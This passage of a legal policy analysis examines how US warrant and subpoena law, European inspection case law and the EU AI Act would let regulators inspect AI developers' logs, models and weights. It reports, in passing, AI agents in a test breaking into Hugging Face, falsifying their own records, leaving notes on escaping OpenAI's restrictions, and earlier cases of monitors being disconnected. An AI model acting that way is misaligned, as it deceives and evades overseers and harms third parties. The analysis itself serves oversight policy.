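| What they may not do | Copy weights, open records of unrelated models, read customers' conversations | The same, and add tests of their own without going back to the judge |

A judge could protect a company most by setting the limits in the last two rows. The Court said little about such limits in *Camara* because there is little a housing inspector can do once inside a flat. An inspector with white-box access could retrain a model to bring back a dangerous ability, or read years of research notes while looking for one alert. A warrant that authorised "access to the model" would leave those choices to the inspector, which is the discretion the Court objected to. A competent judge would want each permitted act listed,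 and would probably need an independent expert to explain them.

The plan's criteria would need to be neutral. A threshold based on computing power meets that test because it doesn't depend on what officials think of a company. A criterion such as "models that raise national security concerns" would let an agency single out a company that had annoyed the White House. Most of the arguing would happen once, when the agency wrote the plan, and companies could take part in public. The government would probably struggle to persuade a judge that the criteria were neutral if it kept the plan secret, as it has with the August framework.

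Advance notice of an inspection also allows time for tampering. Logs are easier to alter than wiring, and in the Hugging Face case some of the agents had worked on falsifying their own records. An *ex parte* warrant would deal with part of this problem. The majority in *Patel* suggested that an officer who reasonably suspects a hotel will tamper with its register can guard it until a hearing. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an order to freeze the relevant logs and keep a sealed copy on the company's own systems. The company could then make its objections in court without anyone having the chance to alter the logs first.

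### Subpoenas

A government that wants a company's documents can usually get them with a subpoena, which has to meet a much lower standard than a warrant. The leading cases are *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), about a newspaper company's wage records, and *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on their compliance with an earlier order. In both, the Supreme Court held that the agency needed only a purpose within its legal authority, a reasonably definite demand, and material relevant to the inquiry, not probable cause. An agency may investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

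The Supreme Court restated the test in *See*, saying that a subpoena must be limited in scope, relevant and specific enough that compliance is not unreasonably burdensome. The company can ask a court to review the demand before it is penalized for refusing. The Court called these "rather minimal limitations". Administrative subpoenas are also very widely available. The majority in *Patel* cited a 2002 Justice Department report that counted about 335 separate powers to issue them in the federal executive branch alone.

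The argument for requiring individual suspicion is therefore much weaker when an agency demands documents than when it seeks to enter premises. An agency could demand a developer's test reports, incident reviews and emails about a release without suspecting the developer of wrongdoing. Courts do not currently read the Constitution to require such suspicion, though a legislature could require it.

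Weights are a harder case. Many legal definitions of a document are broad enough to cover them. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), served on OpenAI after the break-in, shows how a subpoena could cover weights almost by accident. It takes its definition of "Document" partly from a federal evidence rule that covers numbers recorded in any manner. Request 7 calls for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model that took part in the attack, which, read literally, includes the weights.

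The state's lawyers probably weren't thinking of weights when they wrote the 16 requests. None of the requests mentions weights, and the instructions are to produce electronic documents as images of letter-size pages, with no more than 1,000 images per folder. At 500 numbers per page, a model with a trillion parameters would fill two billion pages and two million folders.

If a state insisted on the weights, a developer would have good arguments against the demand under the ordinary subpoena test. Investigators could learn almost nothing from the weights alone about whether the company had misled consumers, so the weights have little relevance unless the state also plans to run the model. Running it would require specialised hardware and people who know how to use it. The state would also be storing a copy of one of the world's most capable hacking tools. A judge could reasonably find that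 burden excessive when investigators could answer the same questions using logs and test reports. But this is a prediction about how a judge would apply a flexible standard, and a better-equipped agency with a narrower request might get a different ruling.

A traditional subpoena reaches things that already exist, so it is a poor fit if investigators instead want the company to run tests they have designed, because the results don't exist until someone runs them. Alabama does ask OpenAI to write new material, including a detailed description of its safety measures, but that is closer to answering a question than to running an experiment. A subpoena should also specify its demand fully in advance. Investigators can't do that if they choose each prompt after seeing the last answer, as they tend to in testing.

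The other side can point to civil litigation, where federal rules let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic material that its opponent holds. Judges are thus used to the idea that examining software may mean running it. But those rules normally apply only once someone has sued, and an agency's power to investigate before suing depends on the wording of its own statute. A legislature that wants regulators to test models should say so expressly. Otherwise the first serious dispute will be about whether the power to request documents includes the power to prompt a model.

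### Going to the cloud provider

The government might also bypass the developer and approach the company whose data centres hold the model. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. Lu argues that the doctrine should not apply to the content of encrypted files. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services that let customers hold their own encryption keys, and a customer who pays to keep even the provider out has a strong claim to expect privacy. Courts have not settled the point, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create such an expectation.

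Lu thinks a law would probably survive if it required the provider only to report what it already knows, such as how much computing power a customer used. But if the law makes the provider search customers' training data for signs of a dangerous model, courts may treat the provider as an agent of the government and hold its search to the same standard as one by the police. Lu is writing about customers in general, many of them much smaller than OpenAI, but a frontier developer that rents its machines would have the same protection under this argument. A regulator may therefore not be able to avoid the warrant question by having the provider do the search.

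### The state actions against OpenAI

State attorneys general used these powers soon after the Hugging Face break-in, and some had begun before it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that the coalition was already asking OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics in June 2026.

On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything related to the unreleased model, and warned that destroying evidence could lead to penalties if anyone sued. They also asked OpenAI to stop running the type of test that had led to the attack until it could show that it had such tests under control.

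The letter shows what individual suspicion looks like in practice. The attorneys general cited Hugging Face's technical report, which counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. They also cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, and that earlier tests had found cases of monitoring systems being disconnected. This evidence was all public and would probably have satisfied a judge that inspecting the relevant logs was justified, but it came too late to prevent anything.

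Alabama followed with its subpoena on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws as the legal basis. These laws are a slightly odd fit, because the victim was another AI company and most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. The state may have a theory based on what OpenAI told its customers about safety. The subpoena standard doesn't require the state to prove that theory first, only to show that the material is relevant to a lawful investigation. OpenAI told CNN, in a statement carried by KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026), that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities.

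Some of Alabama's requests are narrow enough, such as the one for a description of the safety measures around the test, but others are very broad. In Request 8, the state asks for the name of every employee, officer or agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that this request has no date limit and isn't confined to the Hugging Face evaluation. The state presumably wants witnesses, but an engineer who knows that a complaint will put their name on a list for the attorney general may decide not to write it down. That would be bad for Alabama too, since Marshall had signed the August letter demanding protection for whistleblowers.

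The press release also accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" while announcing an investigation into what had happened. The accusation may be fair, but it illustrates why the *Patel* majority wanted a neutral reviewer available when an elected official decides how much of a company's paperwork to demand.

California has an advantage over Alabama because OpenAI made it specific security commitments. According to a Politico story summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta opened an investigation after clearing OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before. As part of that deal, the company signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Bonta can therefore ask whether OpenAI kept its promises, and the committee's records are an obvious place to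 look. The relevance and limits of a request for those records would be much easier to explain to a judge than those of Request 8.

### Challenging a state subpoena in federal court

A company that objects to a state subpoena usually negotiates, then asks a state court to narrow or quash it. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed some recipients to sue in federal court instead. The case, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, began when New Jersey's attorney general demanded 28 categories of documents from a religious non-profit that counsels pregnant women, including the names and employers of many of its donors. First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that the demand violated its supporters' freedom of association. Lower courts dismissed the suit, reasoning that First Choice had not been harmed because no state court had yet ordered it to comply.

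The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices found that a demand for donors' names, backed by a threat of contempt, could discourage people from giving even before any court enforced it, according to Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*. State officials' promises of confidentiality did not remove the injury. WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears* reported that the American Civil Liberties Union had backed the group's free-speech concerns despite supporting abortion rights. The ruling settled only that First Choice could sue. In June, the group returned to federal district court to seek an order blocking the subpoena, according to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026).

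It is uncertain how much this helps an AI developer. *First Choice* relied on a civil-rights statute that covers state officials, so the ruling offers no new way to challenge a federal agency. It also dealt only with the right of association, and the law firm Troutman notes that courts have yet to decide how to treat challenges based on other rights. OpenAI could argue that Request 8 discourages its staff from speaking to one another about safety. That somewhat resembles the donors' complaint, but employees of a company are not supporters of a cause, and a court might not accept the comparison. A demand for logs or weights would be even less like the facts of *First Choice*. The developer would probably have to challenge it in state court, where the low standard for subpoenas would still apply.

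### Emergencies

In *Camara* the Court still allowed officials to act without a warrant when there isn't time to get one. It cited earlier cases in which officials had seized spoiled food, required smallpox vaccination, imposed a quarantine and destroyed cattle with tuberculosis. It added that routine inspections are different because they usually don't need to happen on a particular day.

In all of these examples, officials were responding to a danger rather than looking for evidence. A similar danger might arise if an AI developer's agents were attacking a hospital's network and the developer couldn't or wouldn't stop them. Officials could reasonably enter the data centre, read enough of the logs to identify the agents and shut them down. Fine-tuning the model to see what else it could do, or leaving with a copy of the weights, would be much harder to justify.

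The exception would have helped little in the Hugging Face case. There was an emergency between 11 and 13 July, while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, but no official knew that OpenAI was the source. OpenAI had stopped the tests by the time it told the public on 21 July. The only urgent need left was to preserve evidence, and an order to freeze the logs would have been enough for that.

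The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem, involving fires, in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978). Firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building, and they may stay for a reasonable time afterwards to find out how the fire started. Investigators who come back later need an administrative warrant, or an ordinary criminal one if they are gathering evidence of arson. On that approach, officials who had entered in an emergency to stop OpenAI's agents could have stayed long enough to work out how the agents were getting onto the internet. To find out why staff had let the test continue in June, the officials would have had to come back with a warrant or send a subpoena.

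## How European courts limit inspections of companies

European officials can often search a company's offices without asking a judge first, but the company can ask a court afterwards whether the inspection was justified, and the court can stop officials from using what they found. US law mostly limits searches without a judge's prior approval to emergencies and closely regulated industries.

Two courts have made most of the rules that limit inspections. The European Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds all EU members and many other countries. Their leading cases on inspections concern price-fixing and tax.

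### Surprise inspections in EU competition law

In January 1987 officials from the European Commission tried on three days to inspect Hoechst, a German chemical company. They suspected makers of PVC and polyethylene of fixing prices and delivery quotas. Hoechst refused to let them search without a warrant, and the Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for each day of delay. A Frankfurt court at first refused to issue a warrant because nobody had shown it any facts to support the suspicion. Germany's cartel office obtained one on 31 March, and the inspectors got in two days later, by which time Hoechst owed 55,000 ecus.

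Hoechst challenged the inspection and the penalty and lost. In *Hoechst AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that the right to the inviolability of the home did not cover business premises. It recognised a weaker protection for companies, against "arbitrary or disproportionate intervention" by public authorities. The Commission therefore had to tell a company what it was investigating and which facts it presumed, but did not have to disclose its evidence. If the company resisted, inspectors could not force their way in without help from the national authorities.

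Within those limits, the inspectors could look for things they did not know existed. The Court reasoned that a right of entry would be useless if officials could ask only for documents they could already identify. As the Hugging Face case showed, the same restriction would make a right to inspect an AI developer's logs useless.

National judges still had to decide how closely to examine the Commission's requests for help. In September 1998 a judge in Lille let officials enter the premises of Roquette Frères, which the Commission suspected of dividing up the market for sodium gluconate, a chemical used in industrial cleaning and concrete. The judge approved the application on the day it arrived. It included the Commission's decision and a copy of the *Hoechst* judgment, but no evidence. France's highest court asked whether a judge could refuse such an application.

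In *Roquette Freres* (2002), the European Court of Justice held that a national judge must check that the use of force would not be arbitrary or disproportionate to the subject of the investigation. The judge may ask the Commission to explain why it suspects a breach and how serious the suspected breach is, but may not demand the Commission's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU courts can review whether it is necessary, and they usually do so after the inspectors have left.

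The European Commission inspected Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, three times in 2011 without a court's permission. Deutsche Bahn argued that court review after an inspection came too late. The EU's lower court, the General Court, ruled that officials need no prior authorisation if there are adequate safeguards, according to the legal news site Lexgo. For example, the inspection decision must state the inspection's subject, purpose and start date, and the penalties for refusing to cooperate. The Court of Justice agreed in 2015, relying heavily on the company's right to have a court review the facts and the law afterwards.

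Deutsche Bahn did win its challenge over the documents the inspectors had taken. According to Lexgo's *Information seized during dawn raids must relate to subject-matter* (2015), the inspectors found documents about possible misconduct by a subsidiary, DUSS, that the first inspection decision did not cover. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission may open a new inquiry into something its officials find by chance. But the Commission had told the inspectors about its suspicions of DUSS before the inspection, so the Court did not accept that they had found the documents by chance, and it annulled the second and third inspection decisions.

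Accidental discoveries will be harder to distinguish from deliberate searches when the company is an AI developer. An inspector reviewing a million pages of transcripts will probably use an AI tool, which can search for anything the inspector requests. A court would want to see the inspector's instructions to the tool before accepting that a discovery was accidental.

### Serious indications

Before a surprise inspection, the European Commission must have "sufficiently serious indicia" that the company has broken competition law. This evidence must amount to more than a hunch or an interest in the industry, but it need not prove a breach. The law firm Hengeler Mueller (2022) describes how the General Court applied this standard to inspections of the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché. The court established what evidence the Commission had when it ordered the inspections, then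 assessed whether that evidence was sufficient.

Much of the evidence came from interviews with 13 suppliers, some held as late as the day before the Commission adopted the decisions. In March 2023, the European Court of Justice (2023) ruled that the Commission should have properly recorded these interviews. Without them, the evidence was too weak, so the Court annulled the inspection decisions. White & Case, which represented one of the companies, adds in *The EU Court of Justice annuls the inspection decisions* that the Commission must also confirm the content of such interviews with the people it questioned.

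Andersson observes in *Two Courts* (2023) that procedural mistakes of this kind can harm the Commission. They also hurt the companies, which were inspected in 2017 and waited six years for the final ruling. The Commission eventually closed the case without finding an infringement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.

An AI regulator might easily make the same mistake if it acted on a phone call from a worried engineer and kept no proper record. The duty to record interviews comes from competition law and might not apply to an AI regulator. But a court reviewing an inspection years later can judge only the evidence officials kept.

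### The right to privacy of a company

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's private life, home and correspondence. In 1992 the European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to some business premises. In *Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), it confirmed that companies could rely on Article 8 and found that France had violated it. French inspectors had entered the offices of 56 road-building companies on a single day in 1985 and taken several thousand documents. No judge had approved the operation, and the law at the time let officials decide how many inspections to make and on what scale.

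Six months later, the European Court of Justice took *Colas Est* into account in *Roquette Frères*, which moved EU law away from its position in *Hoechst*. It also repeated the Strasbourg court's warning that officials may be entitled to interfere more with a business than with a home.

Under Article 8, officials can inspect a company without a judge's prior approval if other protections make up for its absence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* gives the example of Delta Pekárny, a Czech bakery company that competition officials inspected without prior authorisation from a judge. No court effectively reviewed afterwards whether the inspection had been necessary, and there were no rules on destroying the copies officials took. The European Court found a violation of Article 8. A law that let officials copy model weights would need rules on destroying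 the copies.

### Copying a whole server

The closest European precedent for a demand for model weights is a Norwegian tax case. In March 2004, tax auditors asked Bernh Larsen Holding for a copy of everything on a server it shared with four other companies. It was willing to let them examine the server but not to hand over a complete copy, partly because so much of the data belonged to others.

In *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, by five votes to two. The companies had not clearly separated their files, so the auditors could not tell in advance which ones mattered. The companies could object, and the tax office kept the backup tape sealed until it had dealt with their complaint. They could have someone present when officials opened the tape, and the office had to delete its copy after the audit. The court thought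 the tax office's demand was less serious than a criminal search because refusing it had only administrative consequences. The dissenting judges thought the Norwegian statute was too vague to justify taking so much data.

Norwegian courts continue to read these powers broadly. Raa and Matre's *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal mobile phones* describes an April 2026 ruling that lets auditors copy a manager's own phone in some circumstances if it probably contains business information. The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter about lawyers' files. Its *Factsheet* on new technologies includes a case in which investigators seized and examined all the data from a law office. The court held that they had gone too far because nobody had given specific reasons for such a sweeping search.

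A government could cite *Bernh Larsen* to show that officials may sometimes take a complete copy, even when most of it turns out to be irrelevant. But the auditors needed the copy to sort relevant files from irrelevant ones, and weights cannot be sorted that way. Stolen weights could also let criminals attack people who had nothing to do with the inspection, whereas a lost tax tape would mainly hurt the companies whose data was on it.

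### The proportionality test

If a European regulator demanded a copy of a developer's weights because it suspected the company of falsifying safety tests, the Strasbourg court would first ask whether the demand interfered with a right under Article 8. In *Bernh Larsen*, it accepted that copying the server interfered with the companies' "home" and correspondence. A weights file contains no letters or emails, so a developer would have a stronger Article 8 claim if officials came onto its premises to get the file.

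The court would then ask whether the interference was "in accordance with the law". A statute that merely authorises inspections may not be enough. In *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered inspections in which Italian tax officials had examined, copied and sometimes seized business records. The court's *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025) explains that it accepted that Italian law gave the officials a general legal basis. However, that law did not set clear conditions for authorising inspections, according to Law and Pluralism's *Italgomme Pneumatici s.r.l. and Others v. Italy*. Companies also had no effective way to challenge an unlawful inspection, before or after it took place. The judges were unanimous and told Italy to change its legislation and practice.

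Italy amended its law in 2025, but Rovagnati (2025) argues in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* that the amended law still does not comply with the judgment. In early 2026 the court ruled against Italy again, this time over tax officials' access to individuals' bank data (Data Protection Report, 2026). A law that let a regulator demand "any access it considers necessary" to an AI model would probably have the same weakness as the Italian law.

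The government would easily meet the next requirement, a legitimate aim, because Article 8 allows interference to protect public safety, prevent crime and support a country's economic well-being, among other aims.

A regulator would find it hardest to show that the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". The court would look for relevant and sufficient reasons, consider whether officials could have got what they needed less intrusively, and check the safeguards against abuse. The EU courts similarly test whether a measure is suitable, goes no further than necessary and is worth the burden it imposes. A regulator investigating falsified tests could probably justify reading the test records and running the model again on the developer's machines. To justify taking the weights, it would need to explain why those steps had failed or why it could not trust the machines.

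### Review before or after

Hoechst was already accruing a daily penalty when the president of the European Court of Justice refused to suspend the Commission's decision. The Commission had argued that the opportunity to request a suspension protected companies as well as a warrant would. In the United States, by contrast, *Patel* requires an opportunity for neutral review before any penalty for refusing an inspection.

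EU competition law is also stricter than US law about when a company can be inspected. Under *Camara*, a neutral plan can justify inspecting a business that nobody suspects, whereas the Commission needs serious indications of wrongdoing by the particular company before a surprise inspection. But European tax officials can usually audit a company without suspecting it of anything, and Article 8 does not always require individual suspicion.

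Court review after an inspection works reasonably well for documents, because a court can exclude them as evidence and order officials to return them. It works badly for model weights, because if someone steals the government's copy in the first month, a ruling six years later that officials should never have taken it cannot undo the theft. European law therefore gives a regulator a fairly good case for inspecting records and testing models without a judge's prior approval, but a much weaker one for copying the weights.

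### The Paris search of X

On 3 February 2026, French investigators searched the Paris offices of X, the social network with a built-in chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The search was part of a criminal investigation, not a regulatory inspection, and followed a year of increasingly serious allegations.

The case began with two complaints in January 2025, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior public official, alleging that someone had used X's algorithm for foreign interference. In July the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) assigned the case to the gendarmerie after its own checks and contributions from French researchers and public institutions. On 19 July the office asked X for access to the recommendation algorithm alone and offered a secure channel for sharing it, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated'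 French probe*. X said the request also covered real-time data, and refused it.

The prosecutors widened the investigation in November to cover child sexual abuse images and Holocaust denial. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, notes that Grok had produced posts in French questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. The prosecutors also said that X had replaced its child-protection tool with an in-house system. X's reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house fell by 81.4 percent between June and October 2025, according to Devdiscourse's *FACTBOX-Why are French prosecutors investigating Elon Musk's X?*. In January 2026, the prosecutors added sexual deepfakes to the investigation after Grok generated large numbers of them.

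When it announced the search, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed seven suspected offences, including fraudulent extraction of data and tampering with a data-processing system. It did not disclose what investigators were looking for or what they took. No one has confirmed that they sought Grok's weights, or that the search was a second attempt to get the algorithm. X denied wrongdoing and called the investigation "politicized" in a statement reported by The Express Tribune's *French police raid X offices, summon Musk in widening probe* (2026).

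Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not attend the voluntary interviews set for 20 April. On 6 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) now listed nine offences and asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In a book due out in September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the office's cybercrime section, again called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

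French investigators may have trouble getting evidence from the United States. The US Justice Department told them it would not help investigate X, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Fortune (2026). A search of a Paris office can recover what is there or what its staff can access, but a developer's weights and the engineers who understand them may be in California.

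## The case for escalating powers: the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to give officials access to it, and can fine the developer if it refuses. This power applies even if the weights are stored abroad, so the Commission doesn't need to search an office to reach them. So far, the Commission has only asked for information.

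Supporters of escalating powers think a regulator should begin with the mildest tool that might work, and take a more intrusive step only if that tool fails or someone has flagged a risk. Officials who have read a developer's test reports know which logs to ask for, and may not need the weights at all. A company that wants to keep officials out of its model has a good reason to answer their written requests fully. The approach also suits a small agency, because evaluating a model takes far more work than reading about one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

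The obvious cost is time. Each step can take weeks, and the model may stay in use throughout.

### The steps in the Act

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers: requesting information, evaluating a model and requiring corrective measures. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose model, even one it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing, for technical documentation, summaries of training data and other material relevant to compliance.

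Article 92 covers access to the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may evaluate a model. The office may check whether a company is complying if the information it gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". It may also investigate "systemic risks at Union level" from the most capable models, without first requesting documents. In either case it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need the Board's consent.

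The Act calls its equivalent of frontier models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the risks include large-scale harm from cyberattacks, chemical or biological incidents, and loss of control.

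Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to companies that withhold information or refuse access, although Christoph gives a lower figure for them. A developer therefore can't lower its maximum fine by refusing access.

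| Power | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | A need for the information to check compliance |
| Evaluate a model for compliance (Article 92) | Insufficient information from earlier requests |
| Evaluate a model for systemic risk (Article 92) | A model in the systemic-risk category |
| Require a company to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
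| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | A judgement that this is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine a company (Article 101) | A finding that it broke the rules or refused a demand, deliberately or negligently |

The Commission does not always have to follow these steps in order. It can skip the request for documents if it is investigating systemic risk, and the wording on recalls does not repeat the requirement for an evaluation.

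### Qualified alerts

The Commission also has a scientific panel of independent experts, most of them academics. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must include the relevant facts and a justification. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or require corrective measures.

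The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without an alert and without first finding the model's documents insufficient. Article 92 allows such an investigation "in particular following a qualified alert", so an alert is one example of a good reason to investigate, although Christoph's summary could suggest that it is required. This matters in an emergency, because the AI Office doesn't have to wait for a committee of part-time advisers to vote.

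The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about recent losses of control, self-improving AI systems, and the difficulty of monitoring models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. No alert has become public.

### What officials can ask to see

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

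The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and modify the "system state" during an interaction. The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the term presumably covers pausing a model in the middle of a task, changing its activations or memory, and seeing what it does next. Officials may receive every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and the wording could allow more.

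The company also may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds for access. This is sensible because any test that needs thousands of runs would be impractical if the interface answered only one prompt a minute.

Officials can even tell the company to stop logging what they do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The logs could reveal the test questions, and the developer might then train its model to pass the test. But the company also uses access logs to notice when someone is stealing its weights. If officials have access to both the weights and the hosting systems, switching off the logs could hide a thief using an official's account. The Commission could reduce this risk by leaving the security logs on and hiding only the content of its tests, though the regulation doesn't require this.

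Each access decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". These requirements are the main limits on how deeply officials can examine a model. The regulation does not specify whether "access to model weights" means examining them on the developer's machines or receiving a copy. This is the question that worries developers most, and each access decision would have to settle it.

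The Act does give some protection to the data officials collect. Under Article 78, authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation applies the same duties to outside experts.

### Experts and interim measures

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or have had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. This could be awkward in a field where many of the best evaluators work closely with the companies. METR, for example, had an agreement with OpenAI for its Hugging Face investigation. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify such a group, but the Commission would have to explain why the group was independent enough.

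A company can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. The Commission may also drop an expert who fails to keep information secure.

In an emergency, the Commission can order a model kept off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. It doesn't have to evaluate the model first, so a developer might lose access to the European market before officials have looked at any logs.

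### Where suspicion enters

Article 91 requires no suspicion, and neither ground for an evaluation requires evidence of wrongdoing. A company can face a compliance evaluation because its answers were insufficient, which might mean that it is hiding something or that it is badly organised. The systemic-risk ground could cover any frontier model, because the Act puts models in that category based on their capabilities rather than the developer's conduct. Suspicion first plays a role in the panel's alerts, which concern the danger a model poses rather than whether the company is honest.

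The Act sets no higher threshold for deep access than for shallow access. Under the text, a reason that justifies giving officials an API key could also justify giving them the weights. A legislature that took escalation seriously would probably add a step, such as requiring officials to explain why testing through the API had failed.

### How the rules might fare in court

The European courts might add that step themselves when they judge whether a particular demand is proportionate. Article 92 would help them, because it requires a request for access to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. These requirements, together with the limits in the access decision, are more precise than the Italian tax law that the European Court of Human Rights ruled against in *Italgomme*.

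A developer could argue that the Commission needs serious indications of wrongdoing before evaluating a model, as it does before a surprise inspection in competition law. The argument has some merit, but an evaluation differs from an inspection because the company gets a written request and a deadline, and neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions entering its premises. The EU courts would probably accept an evaluation without suspicion if officials tested the model through an interface or on the developer's own systems. They would have more reason to object if the Commission demanded a copy of the weights without first trying anything else.

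The company's procedural rights are strongest late in the process. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The company then gets access to the file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted confidential documents, but its own employees can't.

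The regulation provides no similar right to reply before officials demand access. The AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its testing and safeguards. A company that refuses access can defend itself before it is fined, but the Commission, which made the demand, also hears the defence and imposes the fine. Neutral review comes afterwards, in the EU courts.

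### The dispute over Mythos

Europe's experience with Anthropic's Mythos models shows why the Commission wanted compulsory powers. The UK's AI Security Institute published tests of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities within six days of Anthropic announcing the model. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, argued in an article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* that the British approach still relied on developers' goodwill, whereas EU law placed duties on them. However, the Commission couldn't enforce those duties until August.

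By June, Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, pointed out that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). The US order barring foreigners from the model may explain part of the wait, but the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June.

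Three months is a long time for a cybersecurity agency to wait for a model that can find thousands of flaws in widely used software. The partners had a head start in fixing their own systems. However, ENISA's access was not an evaluation under Article 92, and there is no public evidence that the Commission used its new powers to obtain it.

The weakness of the British arrangement is that a government can test a model within six days only if the company lets it. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute access beforehand, as Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

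### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety obligations.

Virkkunen said the questions covered how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that she would not name the recipients but said they included some of the most advanced developers. As a second step, the Commission also sent formal requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that hadn't published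 the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

If a company ignores one of these requests, the Commission can send another that exposes it to a fine. This extra stage is easy to miss in the Act, and it gives a slow company more time.

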